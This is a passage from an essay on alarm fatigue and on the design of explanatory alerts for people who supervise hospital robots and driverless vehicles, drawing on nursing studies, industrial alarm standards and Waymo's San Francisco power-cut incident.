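### What frequent alarms do to the people who answer them

The calculation is also weak because it assumes that people respond to the five-hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Much of the evidence on this comes from nurses and the bedside monitors that track patients' heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen.

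In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications. They define alarm fatigue as a loss of responsiveness, with sensory overload and emotional strain, after repeated exposure to alarms that are very frequent or need no action. The publications link it to slower responses, stress, and staff turning alarms down or off. But most of the measurements came from questionnaires, studies disagreed about the effects of workload and night shifts, and the reviewers did not grade the quality of the evidence. Research on remedies is also limited. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of nursing measures in intensive care, found only nine eligible studies published from 2021 to 2025.

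Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward needed no action. When no clinician was in the room, nurses typically took 3.3 minutes to respond to a potentially critical alarm in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They took longer when the patient's monitor had produced more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

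The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the child was, so alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation. It also shows that accuracy alone does not make an alarm useful. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms described the patient's condition correctly, but only 12.9% needed a response. A robot monitor that correctly reported every object pushed 5 millimetres out of place would have the same problem.

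Evidence from Sweden suggests a much smaller effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the confirmation of high-severity alarms by one second, while about five extra alarms an hour did the same for low-severity ones. Confirming an alarm may take less effort than walking to a patient's room, so these times are not directly comparable with those from the children's hospital. Still, staff seem to have prioritised high-severity alarms when alarms became more frequent.

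### Sorting alarms without seeing the trigger

Staff can prioritise serious alarms only if they can tell which ones are serious. At the children's hospital, most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so the alarm was opaque in the sense used for robots, at least until the nurse reached the room. Michels and colleagues mention confusion over what triggered an alarm as a recognised cause of alarm fatigue.

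Nurses use such details when they have them. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), an observational study, concluded that nurses rely on clinical and contextual information to decide how to respond. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that fewer than 1% of alarms needed action. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses in that study responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes to others. The lethal-rhythm alarms are also the most urgent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the trigger.

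Laboratory experiments come closer to isolating it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 256 students control product quality in a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. The researchers kept the alarm system's hit rate and false-alarm rate constant and changed only how often products were faulty, which varied the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90%.

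In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. Among the 35 people for whom at most half the alarms were right, 16 ended up ignoring more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was sensible because the experiment penalised responding to a false alarm and ignoring a real one equally. If one alarm in ten is right and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, a person who ignores them all makes the correct decision 90% of the time. Responding to a random selection is worse, because it wastes effort and still misses most of the real problems.

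In the second experiment, participants could open an image that always showed whether the product was faulty, which took about eight seconds. Almost nobody ignored alarms any more. Even when nine in ten were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But checking reduced how much other work they did. In the groups where at most half the alarms were right, participants completed about 61 orders in a side task, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

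Making the check take almost twice as long reduced checking only a little, but adding a third task reduced it more. In the group with the least reliable alarms, participants went back to ignoring most of them, and 3 of 12 ignored more than 90%.

The operator of a robot alarm that doesn't show what triggered it faces the same choice, usually with a less reliable way to check. The students could always tell from the image whether an alarm was false, whereas an empty corridor on the hospital operator's screen does not rule out a violation a few seconds earlier. She can investigate every alarm thoroughly or treat every alarm as probably false, but without knowing what triggered them, she has no basis for treating some differently from others.

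Suppose the hospital uses the monitor from the start of this section on a fleet that makes 400 deliveries a day, with one violation per thousand deliveries. The operator receives about 20 false alarms a day and a real one roughly every three days. If a porter needs ten minutes to investigate each alarm, checking them all takes more than three hours a day. If the operator ignores them all, the monitor protects nobody, however well it detects violations.

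Now suppose the alert shows the trigger and the camera picture behind it, and this lets the operator dismiss nine in ten false alarms without dismissing a real one. The porter then has about two false alarms a day to investigate, and the share of investigated alarms that are real rises from under 2% to about 15%. The monitor is no more accurate, but the share of clean runs that lead to an investigation falls from 5% to 0.5%. The robot still loses time whenever it stops.

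The benefit shrinks if the alert names the wrong trigger, as with the poster. If a misleading name leads her to dismiss real violations, the share of violations caught falls along with the number of false alarms.

The link between hidden triggers and ignored alarms is still an inference, because none of these studies compared robot operators who could see the trigger with operators who could not. Evidence also suggests that people tire of false alarms even when they know the source. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* surveyed 92 nurses and nursing technicians in São Paulo in 2024. Only three had difficulty identifying the source of an alarm, but 69 reported that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. Showing the trigger would help an operator sort her alarms, but 20 false ones a day would still be unwelcome.

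## What the alert should tell the person who receives it

Refineries and chemical plants had trouble with too many alarms at once long before hospitals had delivery robots. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of the Milford Haven refinery, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before a major incident. According to the guidance, every alarm should have a defined response.

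The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016, and the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it as IEC 62682. Both standards define an alarm as a signal to the operator about a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The word covers the message as well as the signal behind it. According to *Alarm Management*, a guide to the standards by the consultancy exida, this definition excludes signals meant for an engineer or a manager and signals about normal events, such as a valve closing.

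### Reviewing an alarm before anyone has to answer it

Plants apply the definition through a review called rationalization. *Avoid the Domino Effect*, a trade article in Chemical Processing, describes a team from operations, maintenance, safety and other departments going through the alarms one by one. The team asks whether each alarm indicates something abnormal, whether it requires an action and whether another alarm already covers it. For alarms that pass, Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* lists what the team should write down: the consequence of doing nothing, the cause, how to confirm it, the corrective action and the time available. The team assigns a priority only after recording these.

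Suppose the hospital reviews two of its robot alarms in this way. One comes from the written speed rule and gives the person's distance and the robot's excess speed. The other is "norm violation, score 0.93".

| Question | Speed rule | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody responds? | The robot may hit somebody next time | Anything from nothing to an injury |
| What is the likely cause? | Worn brakes, or a policy that reacts late | Unknown |
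| How can the operator confirm it? | Check the speed log and the picture from that second | She has nothing specific to look for |
| What should she do? | Keep the robot stopped, ask whether anyone is hurt, have the brakes tested | Keep the robot stopped and have a look |
| How long does she have? | Until someone wants to restart the robot | The shortest time that any of the forty norms allows |
| What priority does it get? | High | The highest that any of the forty norms would get |

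The opaque alarm fails the middle rows of the review, so the team can't complete the last two properly. Since the alarm could concern any norm, a cautious team has to assume the most serious one. The operator would then receive about 20 false alarms a day at top priority and could no longer use priority to judge urgency. If the team assigns a medium priority instead, a robot in the isolation ward waits as long as one that has nudged a chair. Both standards also endorse written procedures for responding to each alarm, as exida notes elsewhere, but the procedure for this one could give the operator very little guidance.

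A general response can still be good enough. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings without knowing what is burning, because leaving is right for almost any fire. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) found something similar with robots in *Show Me What's Wrong*. They analysed results from 21 people, mostly students, who each supervised three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds a robot veered off its path, and six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped completely. In some rounds, an orange warning icon appeared beside the robot's name, with no reason given.

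With six robots, the icon reduced the median number of complete stops from two to zero, and people redirected stray robots about two seconds sooner. The icon worked without an explanation because the robots had only one kind of fault and people had only one remedy, clicking a point on the path. It also identified the robot, so people knew where to look. The hospital's operator has one alarm for forty norms and at least three possible responses, so she needs more than an icon. But the result is a good reason to send her a bare warning immediately and add the details when they are ready.

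### Reasons that name a condition and reasons that name a symptom

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested what people learn from a robot's account of its own failure. In the study's videos, a robot had to pick up a screw from a bin and put it in a tray. An experimenter sabotaged the task by emptying the bin, moving it or putting the tray out of reach. Each of the 186 participants watched three videos, which together covered all three kinds of sabotage and all three kinds of message.

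The first message was only "I could not complete my task." The second came after the failure and named the step that had failed, using a template that could produce "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". The third came before the robot attempted the step that would fail, and it named the condition that no longer held. To generate this message, the researchers had built small monitors into the robot's task program to check the conditions the program relied on. Participants then chose the cause of the failure from a list.

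| Sabotage | Right cause, no reason given | Right cause, reason after the failure | Right cause, reason before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, 52% of people concluded after the second message that the bin held screws the robot had failed to detect. Only 5% made that mistake when the robot gave no reason. A statement like the one in the template would have been true, because the robot had detected no screws, but people took this symptom for the cause. Somebody who made this mistake would clean the camera instead of refilling the bin.

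People were also more confident after the second message than when they were given no reason (5.7 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale), but the average share of right answers across the three kinds of sabotage rose only from 39% to about 45%. With the third message, confidence was 6.0 and about 73% of answers were right.

The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of content, because the early message also contained a better reason. An after-the-fact message naming the empty bin might have worked just as well. LeMasurier and colleagues point out that different causes need different help, such as moving a container closer or clearing the robot's view, but participants only watched, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would give the right help.

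### Trust is a poor substitute for correct action

Many experiments on explanations measure trust, which is easier to collect than decisions. Trust also rose in the screw experiment, from 3.7 out of 7 with no reason to 4.1 with the late reason and 4.5 with the early one. The late reason raised trust even though it misled half the people who saw the empty bin.

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 participants play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that helped put out the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come. It told 19 players "I'm busy" and the other 19 that it had to help someone evacuate first. In both groups, the robot was available again after 30 seconds. The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

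| Average trust | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the first drop in trust, but trust recovered almost completely by the end. A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed hardly any difference. Average scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 points with it. The event was also a refusal for a good reason, whereas a robot alarm usually concerns a fault.

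The players could not see the evacuation, so they had no way to check the robot's reason. A false reason would probably have restored their trust just as well. The game also could not show whether trust changed what people did, because players needed the robot's help with some fires whether or not they trusted it.

Trust can recover without any explanation if the robot works again. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched a video of a robot and then chose between betting on it and entering a coin lottery, with $2 at stake. People who saw the robot fail and then succeed judged it as reliable as people who saw only a success. Failures hurt perceived reliability least when the robot smoothly carried out the wrong plan, for example by picking up the wrong object. This should worry hospitals, because a robot that moves smoothly into the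 wrong ward may lose less of the staff's trust than one that fumbles a box, even if entering the wrong ward is the more serious error.

An operator needs to trust the robot when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. A message that raises her trust after every failure doesn't help her tell the difference. Experiments on alerts should therefore count how often operators decide correctly, and use trust ratings at most as a supplement.

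### Readable alerts in software operations

Engineers who run cloud software also struggle with opaque alerts. In *Autonomous Monitors for Detecting Failures Early and Reporting Interpretable Alerts*, Hrusto, Runeson and Ohlsson (2024) built a monitor for a Swedish company that sells software for managing product information. Every 15 minutes, two neural networks check 127 measurements, such as processor load and failed requests. If either network finds an anomaly, the system sends the last 15 minutes of logs to GPT-3.5, a language model now well out of date, and prompts it for two debugging suggestions. The engineers receive one message with the affected measurements, their values, the suggestions and links to the dashboards.

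The design responded to a complaint about an earlier version at another company, where engineers had little motivation to examine alerts because they couldn't judge how serious the alerts were. *Enhancing DevOps with Autonomous Monitors* (Hrusto, 2024), the dissertation that includes the study, reports that all seven questionnaire respondents liked the new alerts. They found the suggestions reasonable overall, though sometimes vague, and one concern was that repeated suggestions about the same unresolved error could overwhelm the team. They also asked for fewer measurements and for a summary at the top that would let them judge severity without opening the message.

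The study's abstract claims that engineers "tend to be more efficient" with such alerts, which goes beyond the evidence from the questionnaire and the two weeks of alerts that the engineers reviewed. The review was also partly circular, because an alert counted as a real anomaly if GPT-3.5's suggestions seemed applicable to the problem, and as a temporary glitch if they were vague or repetitive. A convincing but wrong suggestion could therefore have led engineers to count a false alarm as a real anomaly. The study gives decent evidence of what engineers want in an alert, but little evidence that such alerts help them fix faults faster.

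### What people do with a wrong reason

No study yet seems to have given robot supervisors a wrong reason for an alarm and recorded what they did next. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) depends on the assumption that a well-written but wrong account misleads the operator, and acknowledges that this is plausible but untested in its setting. The closest robot experiment is the one with the empty screw bin, but nobody in it had to act.

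Evidence from other tasks mostly supports the worry. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, cites a study of brain imaging in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to its recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong.

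A misleading reason may do less harm than expected, at least when people would have got the answer wrong anyway. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 76 questions that an AI model had got wrong. Those who saw the model's suggestions adopted its wrong answers more than half the time, but they were still right 24.6% of the time, compared with 19.3% for people without help, a difference that could easily be chance. The wrong suggestions seem to have replaced people's own mistakes with the model's. An operator who can see the corridor may have more to lose, because she might have been right without the misleading reason.

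A simple calculation shows how accurate a guessed reason needs to be. If a right reason saves s minutes and a wrong one costs w minutes, guessing saves time on average only if the share of right guesses is above

q* = w / (s + w)

Suppose a right reason saves the porter 6 minutes and a wrong one wastes 4 because he looks for the wrong thing. Guessing the reason then saves time overall only if the guess is right more than 40% of the time. MIND's notes on OpenVLA gave the right failure type in 31% of cases. If the hospital's guesses were that accurate, the porter would lose an average of nearly a minute per alarm. A wrong reason does far more harm if it can lead the operator to restart a robot that has just hurt someone. If that harm is counted as 60 lost minutes, the guess would have to be right about 91% of the time.

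### Keeping the explanation short and checkable

An explanation also takes time to read. At four words a second, an alert of 80 words takes 20 seconds. That delay matters little when the robot is standing safely in a corridor and a porter's visit takes ten minutes, but it matters a great deal if someone is trapped under the robot. The usual solution, which the Swedish engineers asked for, is to put enough in the first line for an urgent decision and the rest after it for anyone who has time.

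The alert can also state how confident the software is. The monitor's own score is a bad way to do this, because 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance of a violation. A count from past alarms is easier to interpret, such as "This label was right in 6 of the last 20 checks." The hospital can only give such a count if someone records what the porter found each time, and 20 checks give only a rough estimate.

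The best-supported remedy is to show the raw evidence next to the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. With a camera picture, the recipient can easily check whether the robot has detected a person or the poster of the nurse. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier work in which people were also more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted, as they do when "Person at 40 cm" appears beside a picture of a poster.

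But the picture has to come straight from the camera. The same work found that misleading visual cues are often more persuasive than errors in text, and that the two together can doubly mislead people. If the software draws a red box labelled "person" around the poster, the picture repeats the detector's mistake and is no longer an independent check on it.

Designers can also require the operator to look at the picture and choose "person", "object" or "can't tell" before the software displays its guess. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this kind of step reduces over-reliance. It takes a few seconds, so it suits a robot that has already stopped safely better than one that is still moving. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI advice, cites experiments with conflicting results on whether people rely on automation more when they are short of time.

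### Three versions of the hospital's alert

Suppose the hospital has a separate learned monitor for each norm. At ten past two, the monitor for keeping half a metre from people raises an alarm, and the robot stops. The software can identify the monitor but not the observation that pushed its score over the threshold. The first version of the alert contains only the score.

> Robot 7: norm violation, score 0.93.

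In the second version, a language model has added a reason.

> Robot 7: norm violation, score 0.93. The robot probably passed too close to a visitor.

This is easier to read but may be worse. The operator's screen shows an empty corridor, which fits the reason given, since the visitor could have walked on. She can't rule it out, so she may spend ten minutes looking for a visitor who was never there.

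The third version keeps what the software knows separate from what it doesn't.

> Robot 7 has stopped in corridor B and will not move until you release it. The alarm concerns the rule that the robot must stay half a metre from people. The monitor's score was 0.93 at 14:10:06, but the person detector found nobody within 3 metres, and the trigger has not been identified. Only 1 of this monitor's last 60 alarms was real. A camera picture from the time of the alarm and video of the ten seconds before it are available. You can either watch the video and release the robot, or send a porter. A patient's bed needs the corridor at 14:25.

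The recipient can read the first two lines in about six seconds and the whole alert in a little over twenty. At 20 alerts a day, she spends about seven minutes reading, less time than one visit by the porter takes. The alert still doesn't explain the alarm, but she learns from it which norm to consider and where to look. The video also covers the seconds before the alarm, when a visitor would have been in view.

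If the trigger were known, as with the poster, the "Observed" line would read "The person detector marked a person at 40 cm" and the next line would give that detection as the trigger. This wording, unlike "person too close", stays true even when the detector is wrong.

The fields do not all have equally good support.

| Field | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is doing now | No direct test | Judgement |
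| Norm at stake | Alarm reviews start from the consequence | Industrial practice |
| What was observed | People found the cause more often when LeMasurier and colleagues' robot named the failed condition | One video experiment, in which timing also varied |
| "Trigger: not identified" | A partial reason misled half the viewers of the empty bin | Judgement with indirect support |
| Time left | Alarm reviews record the time to respond | Industrial practice |
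| Evidence | People over-rely less when checking is easy | Experiments on other tasks |
| Track record | No direct test | Judgement |
| Options | HSE's guidance asks for a defined response | Industrial practice |

Response time is an established part of alarm management in the process industries. *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the second edition of IEC 62682, includes a section on "allowable response time". The alarm's track record is the field in the alert most likely to backfire. In the simulated chemical plant, the busiest participants went back to ignoring unreliable alarms. An operator who reads "1 of 60" on a hectic afternoon may likewise release the robot without opening the video.

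Some operators might take "Trigger: not identified" to mean that nothing happened, and a supplier may not want to advertise what its monitor can't do. But the alternative is to guess the trigger, which is hard to defend given the accuracy of current notes.

A hospital could test this with its own old alarms by showing staff each alarm in one of the three versions, chosen at random, and comparing their decisions with what the porter found. Because so few alarms are real, it would need to add staged violations. About 80 decisions per version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 80% correct. For the version with a guessed reason, staff should decide before they see the guess and again afterwards. *Stuck on Suggestions* measures automation bias this way, by counting how often people abandon a correct judgement for the machine's wrong one.

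## The delay before a person can act

Even a good alert has no effect until somebody acts on it, and the hospital robot blocks its corridor in the meantime. The delay has seven parts. The monitor has to detect the problem, the network has to carry the alert, and the alert may have to queue behind others. The operator then has to notice the alert, understand the scene and decide what to do, and the command has to take effect.

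Companies that run driverless vehicles have disclosed some of these times. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about the remote staff who help their vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and Waymo, which runs robotaxis, replied on 17 February, four others on 3 March, and Tesla on 26 March. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds figures from later correspondence. Where the companies did not report part of the delay separately, the table uses the closest results from other settings.

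| Part of the delay | Measured value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 steps after the failure began | Ahmed and colleagues' monitor, in simulation |
| Transmission | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds one way | Averages from four vehicle companies |
| Queue | Normally seconds, in an emergency far longer | Waymo |
| Noticing | 11 seconds for a high-severity alarm | Swedish emergency departments |
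| Understanding | About 8 seconds to check a picture | Manzey and colleagues' simulated plant |
| Deciding | No separate figure | – |
| Command taking effect | 0.08 seconds to reach the car, plus the manoeuvre | Motional, a robotaxi company |

Transmission gets the most attention but is usually the smallest part of the delay. Waymo's median transmission time is 150 milliseconds one way from its US centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half its remote staff work. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, where a person advises but the car drives itself. If a car is stopped and waiting for advice, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than ten seconds spent working out what help the car needs.

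Waymo's letter puts the average time from request to answer, including transmission and the agent's review, at "a matter of seconds". The average can be this short even if some waits are very long. If 10,000 requests take 5 seconds each and another 100 take 20 minutes each, the average is about 17 seconds.

The last part of the delay can also be long. A Waymo car may reject an agent's suggestion or postpone it, for example until a cyclist has passed. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car as a last resort, but only from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool, which it had never used outside training, for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, or about six seconds per car length. If all remote help fails, someone has to go and fetch the vehicle.

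### How unexplained alerts lengthen the queue

Suppose ten operators each need one minute per request, so together they clear ten a minute. If 30 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, the operators need 30 minutes to clear all 300. The last request arrives at minute 10 and gets its answer at minute 30, so it waits 20 minutes. In general, if requests arrive at a rate a for T minutes and the operators can clear c a minute, the last one waits

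T × (a/c − 1)

Now suppose the alerts don't show what triggered them, and each takes two minutes to understand and answer. The operators then clear only five a minute, and the last alert waits 10 × (30/5 − 1) = 50 minutes, two and a half times as long as when each alert took one minute.

Unexplained alerts also cause delays on a quiet day, when six requests arrive each minute. At that rate, operators with clear alerts are busy 60% of the time. With unexplained alerts, the backlog grows by one request a minute, so after an hour a new request waits 12 minutes. The employer would need at least 12 operators to stop the backlog from growing, and 20 to handle a surge as well as it could with clear alerts.

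Two minutes is an assumption, and an experienced operator may recognise many unexplained alerts at a glance. But even a little more time per alert matters when operators are already busy.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. That evening, the requests came faster than the agents could answer them.

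Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city replied with its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two documents give this sequence.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are out. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
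| 15:00 | Waymo starts returning some cars to its depots because its own buildings have lost power. |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way and delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 17:53. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
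| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says that not all of these stops were at dark traffic lights and some were due to congestion or other drivers. After more than 96% of the stops, the cars drove on by themselves. People had to retrieve the cars after the rest, at least 63 times according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

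Emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the telephone. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. One bus or tram was stuck behind a Waymo car for 41 minutes, and the city's transport agency thinks its records miss many such cases because staff were too busy to write them down.

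The backlog of requests does not explain every blockage. The car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before the surge. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource acknowledged that the power cut also interfered with the connection to the cars. Requests may therefore have travelled more slowly just as there were more of them. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that agents may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

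Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The sequence of events mostly supports him, since Waymo kept the service running for almost an hour after requests surged. But Waymo also designed each car to wait in the road for an answer. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

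### What changed afterwards

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Both remedies depend on knowing what the requests are about. Software can recognise 300 reports of "traffic light dark" as one problem, which a manager can answer once. But if 300 hospital robots sent "norm violation, score 0.93", their operators would have to examine the alerts one at a time to find out whether they had anything in common.

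The city asked the commission to require emergency plans, joint exercises with public agencies, and disclosure of where cars stall and for how long. Markey's office announced a bill with standards for transmission times, the location and qualifications of remote staff, and reporting. A limit on transmission times alone would probably have done little in San Francisco, where most of the reported delay was time spent in the queue.

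California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that let it restrict part of a fleet's operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. Waymo then recalled its fleet twice on the same day, once over closed freeway lanes and once over police officers directing traffic by hand. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* both describe problems with how the cars drive and do not mention remote assistance.

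These incidents may show a different limit of remote help. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars continuously and respond only when a car requests help. In a recall filing from earlier in the year, which Freedom Bunker quotes, Waymo said its cars might fail to recognise a freeway construction zone. If a car doesn't recognise the zone, nothing prompts it to request help with it, so faster answers can't help.

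### What the robot should do while it waits

What a vehicle does during the delay depends on its fallback action. Aurora says its truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop, and staff drive out if remote help doesn't solve the problem. Waymo's cars can keep driving to a suitable place to pull over if they lose the connection. In San Francisco, however, some cars stayed at the intersection while they waited for an answer.

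Markey's office objects that such plans assume the vehicle can reach a safe place without advice. The concern is fair, because whatever confused the vehicle may also make it hard for the vehicle to pull over.

Stopping is often safe for ten seconds but harmful for 40 minutes, as the ambulance crew found. The robot could instead slow down, back away or continue, and the best choice depends on what triggered the alarm. The hospital robot's choices might look like this.

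| Trigger | Stop | Slow down | Back away | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person half a metre ahead | Usually best | May still hit them | Safe only if nobody is behind | Dangerous |
| Entered the isolation ward | Stays where it must not be | Goes further in | Usually best | Goes further in |
| Poster of a nurse | Blocks the corridor for nothing | Loses a few seconds | Loses time | Best |
| Patient's foot under a wheel | Best until someone comes | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |

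Unless a robot knows the trigger, it must use the same action for every row of the table instead of the right one for each. Its designers will probably choose stopping, because that avoids the worst outcomes. Having the robot move to the side of the corridor if nobody has answered within a minute would be less obstructive, but it is safe only if the robot can rule out the last row, which it can't do after an unexplained alarm. Moving aside can be disastrous, as when a Cruise car pulled over in 2023 with a pedestrian underneath it. Unexplained alarms therefore tend to need the most obstructive fallback action, and they also tend to take people the longest to answer.

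The robot must also store the reason it stopped. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the filing about a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, whose instruction still applied. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

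US regulators are investigating a similar pattern around school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports a defect that could lead Waymo cars to slow or stop for a bus and then pass it while its red lights were flashing. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, though it says it has received no citations since March. A hospital robot that stops for a patient should likewise not resume just because the patient has moved out of the camera's view.

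### How many robots one person can supervise

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to the website Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule. The site argues that Waymo's ratio shows how rarely its cars need help. That is plausible for an ordinary day, but outsiders can't check it because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles get help. Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

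The ratio is also a poor guide to emergencies, when many cars need help for the same reason. If each request took a minute, 70 agents could answer 70 a minute. If all 829 cars had been in the blacked-out area at once, one request per car every 12 minutes would have occupied the whole worldwide team. At ten seconds per request, the limit would have been one request per car every two minutes. The number of agents on duty that evening may have been different, but the team's capacity would still have depended heavily on the time per request.

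The same is true of the hospital on an ordinary day. Suppose each robot works for 30 minutes on average before it raises an alert, then stands still until the only operator has dealt with it. Queueing theory treats this like a group of machines that share one mechanic. If there are n robots and each alert takes s minutes on average, the average wait before the operator starts on an alert is

n·s/(1 − P₀) − 30 − s

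P₀ is the share of the time that the operator has nothing to do:

P₀ = 1 / Σₖ [n!/(n − k)!]·(s/30)ᵏ

where k runs from 0 to n. The formula assumes that robots raise alerts independently and that both the working times and the handling times vary at random, following an exponential distribution.

| Robots | Average wait, 1 minute per alert | Average wait, 2 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 seconds | 48 seconds |
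| 12 | 30 seconds | 2.8 minutes |
| 24 | 1.9 minutes | 16.4 minutes |

With 24 robots, doubling the time per alert makes the average wait more than eight times as long and raises the share of time each robot stands still from 9% to 38%. If the hospital wants to keep waits roughly the same, an operator who can manage 24 robots with clear alerts can manage only about 12 with unexplained ones. In a study by Bahodi and colleagues, participants handled six simulated robots well with only a warning icon, but each alert took just a click.

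The independence assumption fails when a broken lift or a faulty software update stops many robots at once. A hospital should therefore staff for such an event, or have a way to answer many alerts at once, as Waymo now does for power cuts.

### When the person arrives too late

A remote operator can prevent a harm only if all seven parts of the delay are over before it happens. An operator who responds later can only review what happened.

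A remote operator usually has too little time to prevent a collision. A hospital robot moving at 1 metre per second reaches a person half a metre away in half a second. If the alert and the returning command each took 150 milliseconds, the operator would have 0.2 seconds to notice, understand and decide. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 67 metres in five seconds. Waymo wrote in its letter that requests to remote agents "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". The car has to avoid collisions itself, so a company can't count its remote staff as protection against them.

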